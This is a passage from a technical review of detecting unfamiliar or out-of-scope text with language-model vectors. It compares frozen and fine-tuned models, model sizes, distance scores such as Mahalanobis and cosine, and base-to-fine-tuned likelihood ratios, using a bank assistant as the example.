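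These results also don't transfer directly to frozen decoder-only models. The Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral vectors come from versions that other researchers had trained further to produce text embeddings, though not on the reference sets. In the first stage of this training, the models learn to predict masked tokens. With mean pooling, the Llama 2 version from this stage averages 0.627 over the 12 test sets, below BERT's 0.677, while the Llama 3 and Mistral versions reach about 0.71. Versions with additional supervised contrastive training reach 0.763 to 0.808. Much of the advantage over BERT therefore seems to come from training that pulls similar texts together, which raw hidden states haven't had. The benchmark also has no encoder fine-tuned on the familiar classes, so it can't show whether frozen vectors match the older procedure.

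Using the final token's vector worked better than averaging the token vectors in most cases, often by a wide margin. For example, with first-stage Mistral vectors on the "for sale" newsgroup, the average AUROC over the ten detectors was 0.720 for the final token and 0.646 for the mean. Since the models had extra training, this result too may not hold for raw hidden states.

*Text-ADBench* also compares distance with prompting the model directly. Each prompt contained 100 familiar texts and instructed an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B to give each of ten new texts an anomaly score between 0 and 1. On SST-2, with positive sentences as the familiar texts, prompting reached 0.821 with Mistral and 0.809 with Llama 3, while detectors that used the embedding versions of these models reached between 0.485 and 0.556. Over all 12 test sets, however, prompting averaged only about 0.55, against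 0.77 to 0.81 for the vectors. On three of the sets, Llama 3 reached exactly 0.500, which is what it would get by giving every text the same score.

The prompts' success on film reviews suggests that a model can distinguish praise from complaint even when the distances between its text vectors barely reflect the difference. A frozen detector may therefore miss a new topic that the same model would recognise if someone described what to look for. To catch such topics this way, the bank would have to run a long prompt and generate an answer for each question. Distance detection avoids this extra computation.

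## How detection changes with model size

A frozen model with 7 billion weights accepts more than half of the new banking requests it should flag, and a larger model might catch more of them. On text from a different domain, every LLaMA model already ranked about 99% of the pairs correctly. That leaves little room for improvement, so the evidence about size comes mainly from harder tests.

### LLaMA from 7 to 65 billion weights

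Liu and colleagues ran their near-OOD test, which splits banking or travel intents in half, on four sizes of Meta's LLaMA model.

| Domain and score | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, cosine AUROC | 0.891 | 0.903 | 0.910 | 0.956 |
| Banking, cosine FPR95 | 58.7% | 51.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% |
| Banking, Mahalanobis AUROC | 0.896 | 0.905 | 0.895 | 0.951 |
| Banking, Mahalanobis FPR95 | 56.8% | 40.8% | 47.2% | 25.5% |
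| Travel, cosine AUROC | 0.887 | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.976 |
| Travel, cosine FPR95 | 73.8% | 73.0% | 52.3% | 7.6% |
| Travel, Mahalanobis AUROC | 0.895 | 0.942 | 0.926 | 0.959 |
| Travel, Mahalanobis FPR95 | 68.0% | 48.5% | 45.8% | 18.2% |

In both domains, the cosine AUROC rises with each increase in model size. On banking, 0.046 of the total gain of 0.065 comes from the last increase, from 30 to 65 billion weights. The Mahalanobis AUROC rises, falls and rises again.

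The drops in AUROC are probably too small to be meaningful. If the test used CLINC150's standard 30 queries per intent, each domain had about 450 queries, which gives an AUROC near 0.90 a standard error of about 0.015. The Mahalanobis drops are 0.010 and 0.016. Liu and colleagues average over five random seeds but don't report the spread, so a more exact check isn't possible.

The last cosine gain on banking is about three times that standard error. Liu and colleagues call the improvement at 65B "a dramatic performance surge" and cite work on abilities that appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Uneven spacing between the sizes doesn't explain the jump, because each model has roughly twice the weights of the one before. But the claim rests on a single large model, and four models are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steady trend with some noise, or from something peculiar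 to LLaMA-65B.

For a bank, the difference between the models matters more at the operating threshold than in the AUROC. With cosine distance, LLaMA-65B accepts one in five unfamiliar banking requests, while LLaMA-7B accepts almost three in five. LLaMA-65B also costs more to run. Liu and colleagues needed four 80-gigabyte graphics cards for it and one for LLaMA-7B.

### Qwen3 from 0.6 to 4 billion weights

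In May 2026, Barkley and colleagues published results for much smaller models, three sizes of Qwen3. They applied label-free Mahalanobis distance and ReSCOPED to mean-pooled vectors from each model. For CLINC150, they fitted the detectors to training queries from all 150 intents, then tested them on held-out queries and the out-of-scope questions. For SST, they drew 500 unfamiliar texts from each of several other collections. The table gives AUROCs, with frozen BERT for comparison.

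| Frozen model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

On CLINC150, both detectors improve with size, and most of the gain again comes between 1.7B and 4B. With 4,500 familiar and 1,000 out-of-scope test queries, the standard error is about 0.008. The Mahalanobis detector's gain from 0.6B to 1.7B (0.011) could therefore be noise, but its gain from 1.7B to 4B (0.036) probably isn't.

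Qwen3-4B's 0.903 looks like LLaMA-7B's 0.896 on banking, but the two numbers come from different CLINC150 tests and can't be compared.

On SST, a far-OOD test, Mahalanobis distance hardly changes with size, and frozen BERT does better than every Qwen3 model.

Barkley and colleagues also compare Qwen3 with three versions of BERT trained further on the reference texts. IMLM continued BERT's original task of predicting masked words. BCAD was trained to distinguish the reference texts from an auxiliary collection. The third version combined the two methods. All three use Mahalanobis distances computed from BERT's 12 layers.

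| Model | CLINC150 AUROC | SST AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, frozen, 12 layers | 0.767 | 0.933 |
| BERT + IMLM | 0.778 | 0.936 |
| BERT + BCAD | 0.812 | 0.970 |
| BERT + IMLM + BCAD | 0.821 | 0.981 |

On CLINC150, even Qwen3-0.6B beats the best adapted BERT by 0.035, but on SST the adapted BERT beats Qwen3-4B by 0.030. None of the adapted BERT versions learned from intent labels. Barkley and colleagues conclude that frozen language models rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels, but their language results include no encoder trained to classify the reference intents. The CLINC150 result shows that a newer frozen model can beat a 2018 encoder adapted without labels.

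AUROC also does not measure how many flags would be false alarms. Barkley and colleagues report AUOUT, the share of flags that are correct, averaged over all thresholds from strict to lenient. Random guessing would score about 0.18 on CLINC150, the share of out-of-scope queries in the test. With Mahalanobis distance, frozen BERT scores 0.447, and Qwen3 scores 0.617, 0.614 and 0.683 from the smallest model to the largest. The best adapted BERT scores 0.476. Moving from frozen BERT to the smallest Qwen3 raises AUOUT by 0.170, and moving to the largest Qwen3, which is almost seven times the size of the smallest, adds another 0.066.

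The detection accuracies in the same results are harder to compare, because those for the older methods come from an earlier paper and probably give familiar and unfamiliar texts equal weight, while those for Qwen3 apparently don't. The best adapted BERT is listed at only 0.756, although a rule that accepts every query would be right for 4,500 of the 5,500 test queries, or 0.818.

### Whether larger models make the detector matter less

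Barkley and colleagues found that the gap between their two detectors, Mahalanobis distance and ReSCOPED, closes as models grow. On SST, Mahalanobis distance outscores ReSCOPED by 0.175 with Qwen3-0.6B, 0.058 with Qwen3-1.7B and 0.002 with Qwen3-4B. They infer that with small models, either a global score such as Mahalanobis distance or a local one such as ReSCOPED can detect unfamiliar text, depending on the dataset, and that with larger models both can.

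In language, the evidence for this comes almost entirely from SST. On CLINC150, the detectors' AUROCs differ by at most 0.006 with every Qwen3 model, even the 0.6B one.

Results from image models add some support. Barkley and colleagues tested three sizes of DINOv3, a family of image models from Meta, using photographs from 200 classes as the reference set and photographs from other classes as the unfamiliar images. The average gap between the detectors shrank from 0.093 to 0.037 to 0.005 as model size increased. The best average AUROC with the largest model was only 0.887, so the detectors did not converge merely because both were near the maximum score of 1.

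The score distributions suggest how this happens. On another image test, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped less under ReSCOPED as the model grew. Under Mahalanobis distance, the familiar images spread out more, but the unfamiliar ones moved outward even farther. Mahalanobis distance assumes that the vectors are Gaussian, but the larger models' vectors did not simply fit that assumption better.

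Barkley and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence may not extend to other detectors. In Liu and colleagues' series, the distance scores perform much better than the output-based ones at every model size. On banking, the energy score rises from 0.722 with LLaMA-7B to 0.826 with LLaMA-65B, but that is still 0.130 below cosine distance. The gap between cosine and Mahalanobis distance is small even with the smallest model and shows no trend. With a larger model, the choice among reasonable distances matters less, but some scores remain poor.

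A distance score can rank unfamiliar texts as more familiar than ordinary ones, and a larger model doesn't necessarily correct this. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, reduced each text to nine numbers that summarise how the hidden states change from layer to layer, then measured its Mahalanobis distance from a reference set of ordinary texts. When Qwen3-0.6B was tested with hate speech as the unfamiliar text, the AUROC was 0.444, so hateful texts tended to score as slightly more familiar than ordinary ones. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine numbers, so they did contain information that helps separate hateful texts from ordinary ones.

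The spread of the groups caused this. A group's average squared distance from the reference mean is the squared distance of its centre from that mean plus the sum of its variances across the features. Suppose familiar texts vary independently in nine features, each with variance 1, so their average squared distance is 9. An unfamiliar group whose centre is one unit from the mean, with variance 0.5 in each feature, has an average of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Most of its members are therefore closer to the reference mean than the average familiar text.

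Saghir repeated the tests on five frozen models, from 360 million to 4 billion weights, using four collections. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and collection, the AUROC stayed on the same side of chance as in the original result, and in the other it was at chance. These results give no evidence that using a larger model within that range turns a backward ranking into a useful one. But the nine features discard most of each hidden state, so distances computed on the full vectors might behave differently.

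Text length can also distort comparisons between models. Saghir adapted an existing score to input texts, and it detected spam with an AUROC of 0.919 on Qwen3-0.6B, but only 0.530 when the spam and ordinary messages were of similar length. Neither the LLaMA nor the Qwen3 series includes this length control, so a difference between two model sizes, particularly on SST, could reflect how strongly each model's vectors encode length.

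### Vector width, training data and generation

A larger model usually has wider hidden states as well as more weights. Each hidden state has 4,096 numbers in LLaMA-7B and 8,192 in LLaMA-65B, compared with 1,024 in Qwen3-0.6B and 2,560 in Qwen3-4B. A wider vector can represent more distinctions between topics, but its covariance matrix is harder to estimate.

Liu and colleagues' banking test used a small reference set, probably about 150 queries, so the reference hidden states have no variation in roughly twice as many directions in the 65B model as in the 7B model. This may be why Mahalanobis distance improves less regularly with model size than cosine distance, which needs no covariance. Barkley and colleagues used 15,000 reference queries, or about 15 per coordinate for Qwen3-0.6B and 6 for Qwen3-4B. The largest model did best despite having the fewest queries per coordinate, so better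 estimation can't explain its lead.

None of these studies repeated the test after reducing every model's vectors to the same number of coordinates, for example by keeping only the 256 directions in which the reference texts vary most. If LLaMA-65B kept its lead under this simple control, its extra width alone would be an unlikely cause.

Training data can also change with model size. Meta trained LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on about 1.0 trillion tokens, and LLaMA-30B and LLaMA-65B on about 1.4 trillion. The larger improvement in detection, from 30B to 65B, therefore happened without more training text. The smaller improvement from 13B to 30B came with more text as well as more weights.

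Comparing models of the same size shows how much training can matter. OPT-6.7B, LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B all have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, but their developers trained them on roughly 0.18, 1.0 and 2.0 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Model | SST-2, frozen, Mahalanobis | SST-2, frozen, cosine | Banking, fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | Banking, fine-tuned, cosine |
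|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.982 | 0.983 | 0.921 | 0.932 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.970 |

On SST-2 the differences are small because all three models score close to the maximum. On banking, Llama 2 leads OPT by 0.046 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.038 with cosine distance, about as much as frozen LLaMA gained between 30B and 65B. However, the banking models had been fine-tuned, so part of the gap may reflect how well each model learned the familiar intents. Comparing frozen models in the same way would separate the effect of model generation from that of size more clearly.

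*Text-ADBench* is consistent with this, since vectors from models of 7 to 8 billion weights gave clearly different results, although those models had extra training to produce text vectors. Comparing BERT with Qwen3-0.6B doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Qwen3-0.6B has about five times BERT's weights but is also seven years newer, reads in one direction and learned from far more text.

The two size series also differ in training. The Qwen3 checkpoints that Barkley and colleagues list don't have "Base" in their names, so they are the versions that Alibaba trained further to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues used LLaMA models without that further training. Detection on CLINC150 improves with size in both series, but combining them into one curve from 0.6 to 65 billion weights would be a mistake.

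A very small model can also do well if its training suits the task. In *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) use a model with about 23 million weights, trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. Their detector groups the vectors of the reference queries into several clusters, learns a boundary around them and rejects queries that fall outside. They report better results than the other methods they tested on CLINC150, Banking77 and StackOverflow (a collection of programming questions), and they say the small model is easier to train and deploy than a large one.

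This is consistent with the size series, which compare models trained in much the same way. It also means that a developer who needs better vectors can run a second, small model beside the assistant instead of using a larger language model.

### Newer and larger models

There is little recent evidence on larger models. When Li and colleagues repeated their layer search on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights, the AUROC generally improved with size. They also ran a statistical test that accumulates evidence as requests arrive and stops once the detector is clearly rejecting them at a higher rate than it would reject familiar traffic. The test generally needed fewer requests with larger models.

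These results come from a readout trained on examples of unfamiliar text. Such a readout can benefit from model size in ways that a distance score can't, because it learns which directions separate familiar from unfamiliar text and can ignore the rest, while a distance score also includes differences in wording and tone. The trend is therefore good evidence that a trained readout can separate the two more easily in larger Qwen2.5 models, but weaker evidence that distances to a reference set become more accurate.

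Larger models don't always detect unfamiliar text better, even within one family. Shaheen and Mendelson's sparse-feature detector did better with the 9-billion-weight Gemma-2 than with the 2-billion one on CLINC150, but worse on three other near-OOD datasets. Differences in procedure can also outweigh differences in size. Li and colleagues' Mahalanobis AUROC for frozen Llama-2-7B on banking intents is about 0.10 lower than Liu and colleagues' for LLaMA-7B, a larger difference than LLaMA gained from 7 to 65 billion weights. Size comparisons are reliable only when the texts, the split and the score stay fixed.

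No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested distance scores on a frozen decoder-only model as large as LLaMA-65B. Barkley and colleagues and Saghir tested models with up to 4 billion weights, and Li and colleagues' size comparison goes up to 14 billion. The claim that a frozen model needs about 65 billion weights to detect new intents well therefore still depends on a 2023 model and two domains of one dataset. The Qwen3 results on out-of-scope questions are weak evidence that newer models might reach the same accuracy with fewer weights, but nobody has published the banking and travel tests for them. Qwen3 also comes in versions with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, so a researcher could run Liu and colleagues' splits on six sizes of one recent model family.

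## What task fine-tuning does to the separation

A bank might fine-tune a smaller model on its own labelled requests because it can't run a model with 65 billion weights, or because it needs a classifier. Training a model to sort the reference texts into classes tends to make text from another domain harder to detect and new topics within the same domain easier to detect. Both effects occur because the vectors of familiar texts split from one cluster into a cluster for each class.

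### How a classification loss blurs domains

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. Training lowers it by moving texts of the same class together and texts of different classes apart. Only reference texts enter the loss, so nothing controls where the model puts texts from elsewhere.

According to Uppaal and colleagues, this is how unfamiliar texts end up between the class clusters. For instance, a sentence pair about a government's dispute with a church might land between the politics posts and the religion posts.

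Unfamiliar texts that lie between topics are hard to detect only if some familiar texts lie there too. After ten epochs, the classifier still misclassifies 14% of the held-out familiar posts, and many of these presumably lie between topics. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar posts must include most of the misclassified ones, so it also accepts unfamiliar texts at similar distances.

The measurements fit this account. After one epoch of cross-entropy training, RTE pairs were on average 27 degrees farther from the nearest topic mean than familiar posts. After ten epochs the gap had grown to 30 degrees, yet the Mahalanobis AUROC had fallen from 0.961 to 0.945. The average unfamiliar text was therefore not moving closer to the topics, so the growing overlap more likely involves a minority of posts and pairs.

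The nearest-neighbour score gives further evidence that the fine-tuned models cluster posts by topic. In these models, detection stays strong until k reaches the number of posts per topic, roughly 400 to 600. Beyond that, the k-th neighbour of a familiar post belongs to another topic, so the distance to it is about as large as it would be for an unfamiliar text. In the frozen model, a large k does little harm because all the posts form one cluster.

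The blurring also seems to increase towards the output. A RoBERTa classifier has an extra layer between the language model and the class scores. When Uppaal and colleagues took the vectors after that layer instead of before it, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 37.3% of RTE pairs, up from 28.5%. Lower layers can keep information about the domain that the top layers lose, which may be why Chen and colleagues did so well by averaging over all layers of a fine-tuned model.

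### Detection over the course of training

The next table shows results for RoBERTa-base at successive stages of cross-entropy training, with Mahalanobis distance as the score. Accuracy is the share of held-out familiar texts that the model classifies correctly.

| Familiar and unfamiliar texts | Epochs | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | 0 (frozen) | 5% | 1.000 | 0% |
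| | 1 | 79.1% | 0.961 | 22.1% |
| | 4 | 85.1% | 0.958 | 23.8% |
| | 10 | 85.8% | 0.945 | 28.5% |
| IMDB, SST-2 | 0 (frozen) | 50% | 0.996 | 0.4% |
| | 1 | 93.8% | 0.951 | 25.4% |
| | 4 | 93.8% | 0.901 | 49.0% |
| | 10 | 93.9% | 0.893 | 61.8% |

Uppaal and colleagues recommend early stopping, which means ending the training before detection declines further. With IMDB as the reference set, the classifier is as accurate after one epoch as after ten, but the share of SST-2 sentences that the detector accepts more than doubles between the first epoch and the tenth. On 20 Newsgroups, stopping after four epochs lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points but also lowers the FPR95 by about five points. A developer can choose when to stop without any unfamiliar texts, by finding the epoch at which accuracy on held-out familiar texts levels off.

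Early stopping recovers only part of the lost separation, though, because most of the decline on RTE happens in the first epoch. Other training objectives don't prevent the decline either. With TAPT, which adds a stage of masked-word training, the AUROC on RTE falls from 0.955 after one epoch to 0.919 after ten. With the contrastive SupCon loss and IMDB as the reference set, the detector ends up accepting 80% of the SST-2 sentences as familiar.

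These curves come from single runs and fluctuate between epochs. With SupCon, the FPR95 on RTE is 20.6% after four epochs, 27.2% after five and 20.6% after six. A difference of a few points between neighbouring epochs is therefore weak evidence for stopping at one rather than the other.

Another option is linear probing, which leaves the language model frozen and trains only a classifier on top of its vectors. This preserves detection completely, but the classifier reached only about 61% accuracy on 20 Newsgroups after 100 epochs, against 86% after ten epochs when all the weights could change. With a model like this, a developer who wants both near-perfect far-OOD detection and a good classifier would have to run a frozen copy beside the fine-tuned one.

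### How the same training sharpens topics

When familiar and unfamiliar texts come from the same domain, detection doesn't suffer if fine-tuning breaks up the domain cluster, because the unfamiliar texts were already inside it. In frozen RoBERTa-base, the familiar NewsCategory topics overlap heavily. After ten epochs of cross-entropy training, their means are 92 degrees apart, and a typical item is 24 degrees from its own topic's mean. The clusters are wider than before but much smaller than the distances between them, leaving empty space where a new topic can stand out.

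Unfamiliar news items do move into that space. Before training, they were barely farther than familiar items from the nearest familiar topic. The gap grew to about 13 degrees after one epoch and 22 after ten.

Detection improves quickly and then levels off. The nearest-neighbour AUROC rises from 0.816 to 0.927 in the first epoch, peaks at 0.934 in the third, and is 0.924 after the tenth. The Mahalanobis AUROC takes longer, rising from 0.550 to 0.829 in the first epoch and to 0.887 by the tenth. Accuracy on the familiar topics rises from 75% after one epoch to 89% after ten, so stopping very early would lose more accuracy here than with IMDB.

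The loss has no term that forces new topics into the empty space between clusters, which may be why the fine-tuned models still accept nearly half of the unfamiliar items. Training strengthens the features that distinguish the familiar classes. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on requests about transfers, balances and card replacements. A request to cancel a card has most of the features that distinguish replacement requests from the other two classes, so it will probably end up in the replacement cluster. A mortgage request is more likely to stand out.

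### Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B with few examples

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains small matrices added to each layer. LoRA adds the product of two narrow matrices, here 16 numbers wide, to a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix. The two narrow matrices hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. With four such additions in each of 32 layers, the model has about 17 million trainable numbers, a quarter of one percent of its size.

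The model learns to write the class name after the input, and only the class-name tokens count towards the loss. The next table shows the cosine AUROC, with FPR95 in brackets, for different numbers of training examples per class.

| Reference set | Frozen | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 banking | 0.891 (58.7%) | 0.905 (51.0%) | 0.962 (25.5%) | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.964 (14.7%) |
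| CLINC150 travel | 0.887 (73.8%) | 0.910 (48.1%) | 0.974 (14.8%) | 0.982 (7.8%) | 0.978 (4.9%) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.998 (0%) | 0.991 (4.7%) | 0.991 (2.3%) | 0.996 (1.3%) | 0.993 (0.7%) |
| SST-2 | 0.990 (0.6%) | 0.954 (25.0%) | 0.973 (4.5%) | 0.991 (0.9%) | 0.993 (0.5%) |

On new banking intents, fine-tuning cuts the share of unfamiliar requests that the detector accepts from almost three in five to about one in seven. Frozen LLaMA-65B does almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.956, so a bank could choose between training a small model and running a large one. On 20 Newsgroups the AUROC falls slightly, as the blurring mechanism predicts, but far less than it did for RoBERTa-base.

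Fine-tuning on ten labelled requests per intent works about as well as using the full training set, which has 100 per intent in CLINC150. This makes fine-tuning practical for a bank that can label a few dozen or a few hundred past requests. Classification also needs more than one example per intent. On banking, the model correctly classifies 58.9% of familiar requests after training on one example per intent, 94.9% after ten and 97.3% after the full training set.

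The few-example columns differ from the frozen column in the size of the reference set as well as in training. Liu and colleagues cut the reference vectors to the number of training examples per class, while the frozen model could use the full validation set. With one example per class, the SST-2 detector compares each new text with only two reference sentences, one positive and one negative. Its weak result (25.0% accepted) may therefore come from the small reference set rather than from the training. On the banking intents, the gain over the frozen model is more impressive because it came despite the smaller reference set.

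Mahalanobis distance fails with one example per class. Each class mean is then identical to its only text, so every deviation is zero and the covariance matrix contains only zeros. The detector gives all texts the same score, and its AUROC is 0.5. On banking, its AUROC rises to 0.863 with five examples per class, still below the frozen model's 0.896, and to 0.958 with the full training set.

Fine-tuning helps the output-based scores most, because the model is now trained to write a class name. On 20 Newsgroups, the AUROC of the highest class probability rises from 0.441 to 0.959. Cosine distance is still better on all four reference sets, but the choice of score matters less than before. On banking, the energy score accepts 22.5% of unfamiliar requests, about the same as Mahalanobis distance (23.1%).

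### Generating the label or adding a classifier head

The usual way to turn a language model into a classifier is to replace the output head, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, with a new layer that has one output per class. Liu and colleagues compared this with label generation on SST-2. They report the results as training curves, without a table of values. The model with the classifier head overfitted the reference task more, and its detection results were consistently worse, especially for the distance scores.

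They explain that generation continues the model's pretraining task. The reference texts still split into class clusters, but these remain well away from the unfamiliar texts.

Differences between the two set-ups make this plausible. With two classes, the loss of a classifier head depends only on the difference between its two outputs, so the model can lower it by pushing positive and negative sentences apart along one direction, whatever happens to the rest of the vector. The new head also starts with random weights, so the first updates adapt the model to an arbitrary layer. With generation, LoRA leaves the original head unchanged, and that head must still pick the right label token from a vocabulary of 32,000. The vectors must therefore still work with a head trained on all kinds of text, which probably limits how far they drift. No one has tested these explanations separately.

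The advantage doesn't hold everywhere. *Diversity-grounded Channel Prototypical Learning for Out-of-Distribution Intent Detection* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) tested both approaches and a new prototype-based method on the CLINC150 splits with LLaMA-7B. The table gives cosine AUROC and FPR95.

| Domain and examples per class | Generated label | Classifier head | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
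| Banking, 5 | 0.962 (25.5%) | 0.924 (39.0%) | 0.970 (21.5%) |
| Travel, 5 | 0.974 (14.8%) | 0.967 (17.6%) | 0.981 (10.3%) |
| Banking, all | 0.964 (14.7%) | 0.964 (19.7%) | 0.971 (14.1%) |
| Travel, all | 0.978 (4.9%) | 0.996 (1.3%) | 0.994 (0.6%) |

With five examples per class, generation beats the classifier head, perhaps because the pretrained model already has some representation of what "transfer" means, while a new output for class 3 starts with no meaning. With the full training set, the two have the same AUROC on banking, and the classifier head has a higher AUROC on travel. The generation results come from the earlier paper, which used a longer training schedule and a different rule for picking the final model, so small differences are hard to interpret. The case for generation is therefore good when examples are few or the unfamiliar texts come from another domain, but weak for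 new intents with plenty of labelled data.

The prototype method trains directly for sharper separation between classes. For each intent, the model processes a short sequence of trainable vectors followed by the intent's name, and the last token's vector becomes the class prototype. Training then moves each request towards its own prototype and away from the others. An additional diversity loss, the sum of the squared cosines between prototypes, pushes the prototypes towards right angles to one another. On banking with five examples per class, adding this loss cut the FPR95 from 32.4% to 21.5%. This fits the idea that free space between classes helps detection, but the evidence covers only one model and two domains.

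### The ratio between a base model and its fine-tuned copy

A fine-tuned model can also detect unfamiliar text through the probability that it gives to the text. A decoder-only model computes this probability by multiplying one factor per token:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Raw likelihood flags texts with a low p(x), so it depends heavily on length. It therefore ranked newsgroup posts and SST-2 sentences backwards. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.1, a sentence of 20 tokens has a likelihood of 10⁻²⁰ and a post of 400 tokens has a likelihood of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Raw likelihood also ranked other short texts backwards. In tests by Zhang and colleagues with a 7-billion-weight Llama 2, it had an AUROC of 0.063 for RTE and 0.002 for Multi30K image captions. It reached 0.755 for IMDB reviews, which are closest in length to the posts.

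Zhang and colleagues therefore use the ratio

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x)

where p_base comes from the pretrained model and p_tuned from a copy fine-tuned to predict the reference texts. A high ratio marks a text as unfamiliar. Suppose the base model gives each token of a six-token transfer request a probability of 0.1, and the fine-tuned copy gives it 0.3. The ratio is (1/3)⁶, or about 0.0014. If fine-tuning barely changes the probabilities for a question about visas, that question's ratio stays near 1. Both models pay a similar price for each additional token, so much of the effect of length cancels.

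By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics, the best possible detector ranks texts by the ratio of their true probabilities under the familiar and unfamiliar sources. The fine-tuned copy approximates the familiar source. Nobody knows the unfamiliar source, so the base model stands in for it, on the assumption that unfamiliar texts will at least be ordinary language. Using the fine-tuned copy's likelihood alone amounts to assuming that the unfamiliar source is equally likely to produce any string of tokens, including gibberish.

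This ratio produced the 1.000 scores for 20 Newsgroups against RTE, SST-2 and IMDB. Length still affects it, because each additional token of a familiar post adds evidence that the post is familiar, while the ratio for a short unfamiliar sentence stays near 1. This helps the detector in most of these pairs. The IMDB result is more convincing, because length helps little there and the detector accepted only 0.1% of the reviews as familiar.

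The near-OOD results, again with a 7-billion-weight Llama 2, come from three collections of requests to an assistant. SNIPS has seven intents, and the test holds out two of them (asking about the weather and booking a restaurant). ROSTD and CLINC150 include their own out-of-scope requests. The last column gives results for the detector from *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, which fine-tunes an encoder with class labels.

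| Reference set | Raw likelihood | Ratio | Mahalanobis with class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

The ratio needs no class labels, and it does best or nearly best on the collections with few classes. On CLINC150 it accepts 38.4% of the out-of-scope requests, while the label-based detector accepts 9.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels carry more information when there are 150 intents than when there are five or thirteen. A larger model, the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, didn't help and reached 0.915. Barkley and colleagues got 0.903 on CLINC150's out-of-scope queries from label-free distances in a frozen Qwen3-4B. The two studies may have divided the data differently, but the gain from fine-tuning and comparing two larger models looks modest.

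The assumption that unfamiliar texts are ordinary language can also fail. On the SMS spam collection, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.866 and accepted 48.7% of the spam, whereas raw likelihood reached 0.960 and accepted 8.8%. Spammers often misspell words to get past filters, so the base model gives their messages a low probability too and the ratio doesn't rise. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the base model with a copy fine-tuned on spam, the AUROC rose to 1.000. This requires examples of the unfamiliar text, which a bank usually lacks.

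Short questions caused a worse failure. MetaMath is a Llama 2 model that other researchers fine-tuned to solve mathematical problems. With school mathematics problems as the familiar texts and general reading-comprehension questions as the unfamiliar ones, the ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of 0.112, far below chance. The AUROC rose to 0.688 when Zhang and colleagues had the model write an answer and computed the ratio for the answer given the question.

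They recommend a related version, the ratio for the answer without the question, and state that its AUROC is always above 0.5. However, their full results include a value of 0.496, and the best version varies between models. For a law model tested on the reading-comprehension questions, the answer-only ratio had an AUROC of 0.908, and the ratio for the answer given the question had 0.392. A developer would need unfamiliar examples to know which version to use.

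The memory needed depends on how the fine-tuning was done. Two complete models with 7 billion weights each take up about 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, twice as much as one. LoRA avoids most of this because both versions share the base weights. Zhang and colleagues add matrices to two weight matrices per layer, about 8 million extra numbers for the 7-billion-weight model, or 17 megabytes. Each text still has to pass through the model twice, once with the added matrices and once without them. Zhang and colleagues don't report how long this takes. A distance score adds very little to the time of a single pass, so a second pass would roughly double the delay. A bank that already runs a fine-tuned assistant needs only one extra pass, because the assistant already performs the other.

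### Other signals from fine-tuned models

The LoRA matrices can themselves supply the vectors. Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond fine-tuning*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on medical exam questions. They compared Mahalanobis distance on mean-pooled vectors from the last layer with the same distance on the outputs of the first, narrowing LoRA matrix at every layer. Each such output has 16 numbers, and there are two per layer, so the joined vector should have 1,024 numbers, although the paper gives 2,048. The unfamiliar questions came from other exams:

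| Unfamiliar questions | Last layer | LoRA outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 0.428 | 0.814 |
| Anatomy | 0.312 | 0.733 |
| College biology | 0.774 | 0.890 |
| Computer science | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Professional law | 0.999 | 0.994 |

Both versions separate medicine from computer science and law. On the last layer, however, anatomy questions from another exam look more familiar than held-out questions from the training collection. This may be because the training collection covers a wide range of medicine, so many of its questions lie far from the mean.

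The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the LoRA matrices, because the two sides also differ in the number of layers, 32 versus one. It also includes no frozen model, so fine-tuning may not have caused the failure on the last layer. A medical model should arguably be able to answer clinical questions from another exam, in which case a low AUROC is not a defect.

Salimbeni and colleagues also kept training the model and tested whether Mahalanobis distance could separate its new vectors for the same questions from the old ones. After 1,000 more training steps, the AUROC for the last layer was above 0.8. A detector that keeps its old reference vectors after a model update could therefore flag familiar requests only because the model has changed. The bank would have to recompute the reference vectors after each round of fine-tuning.

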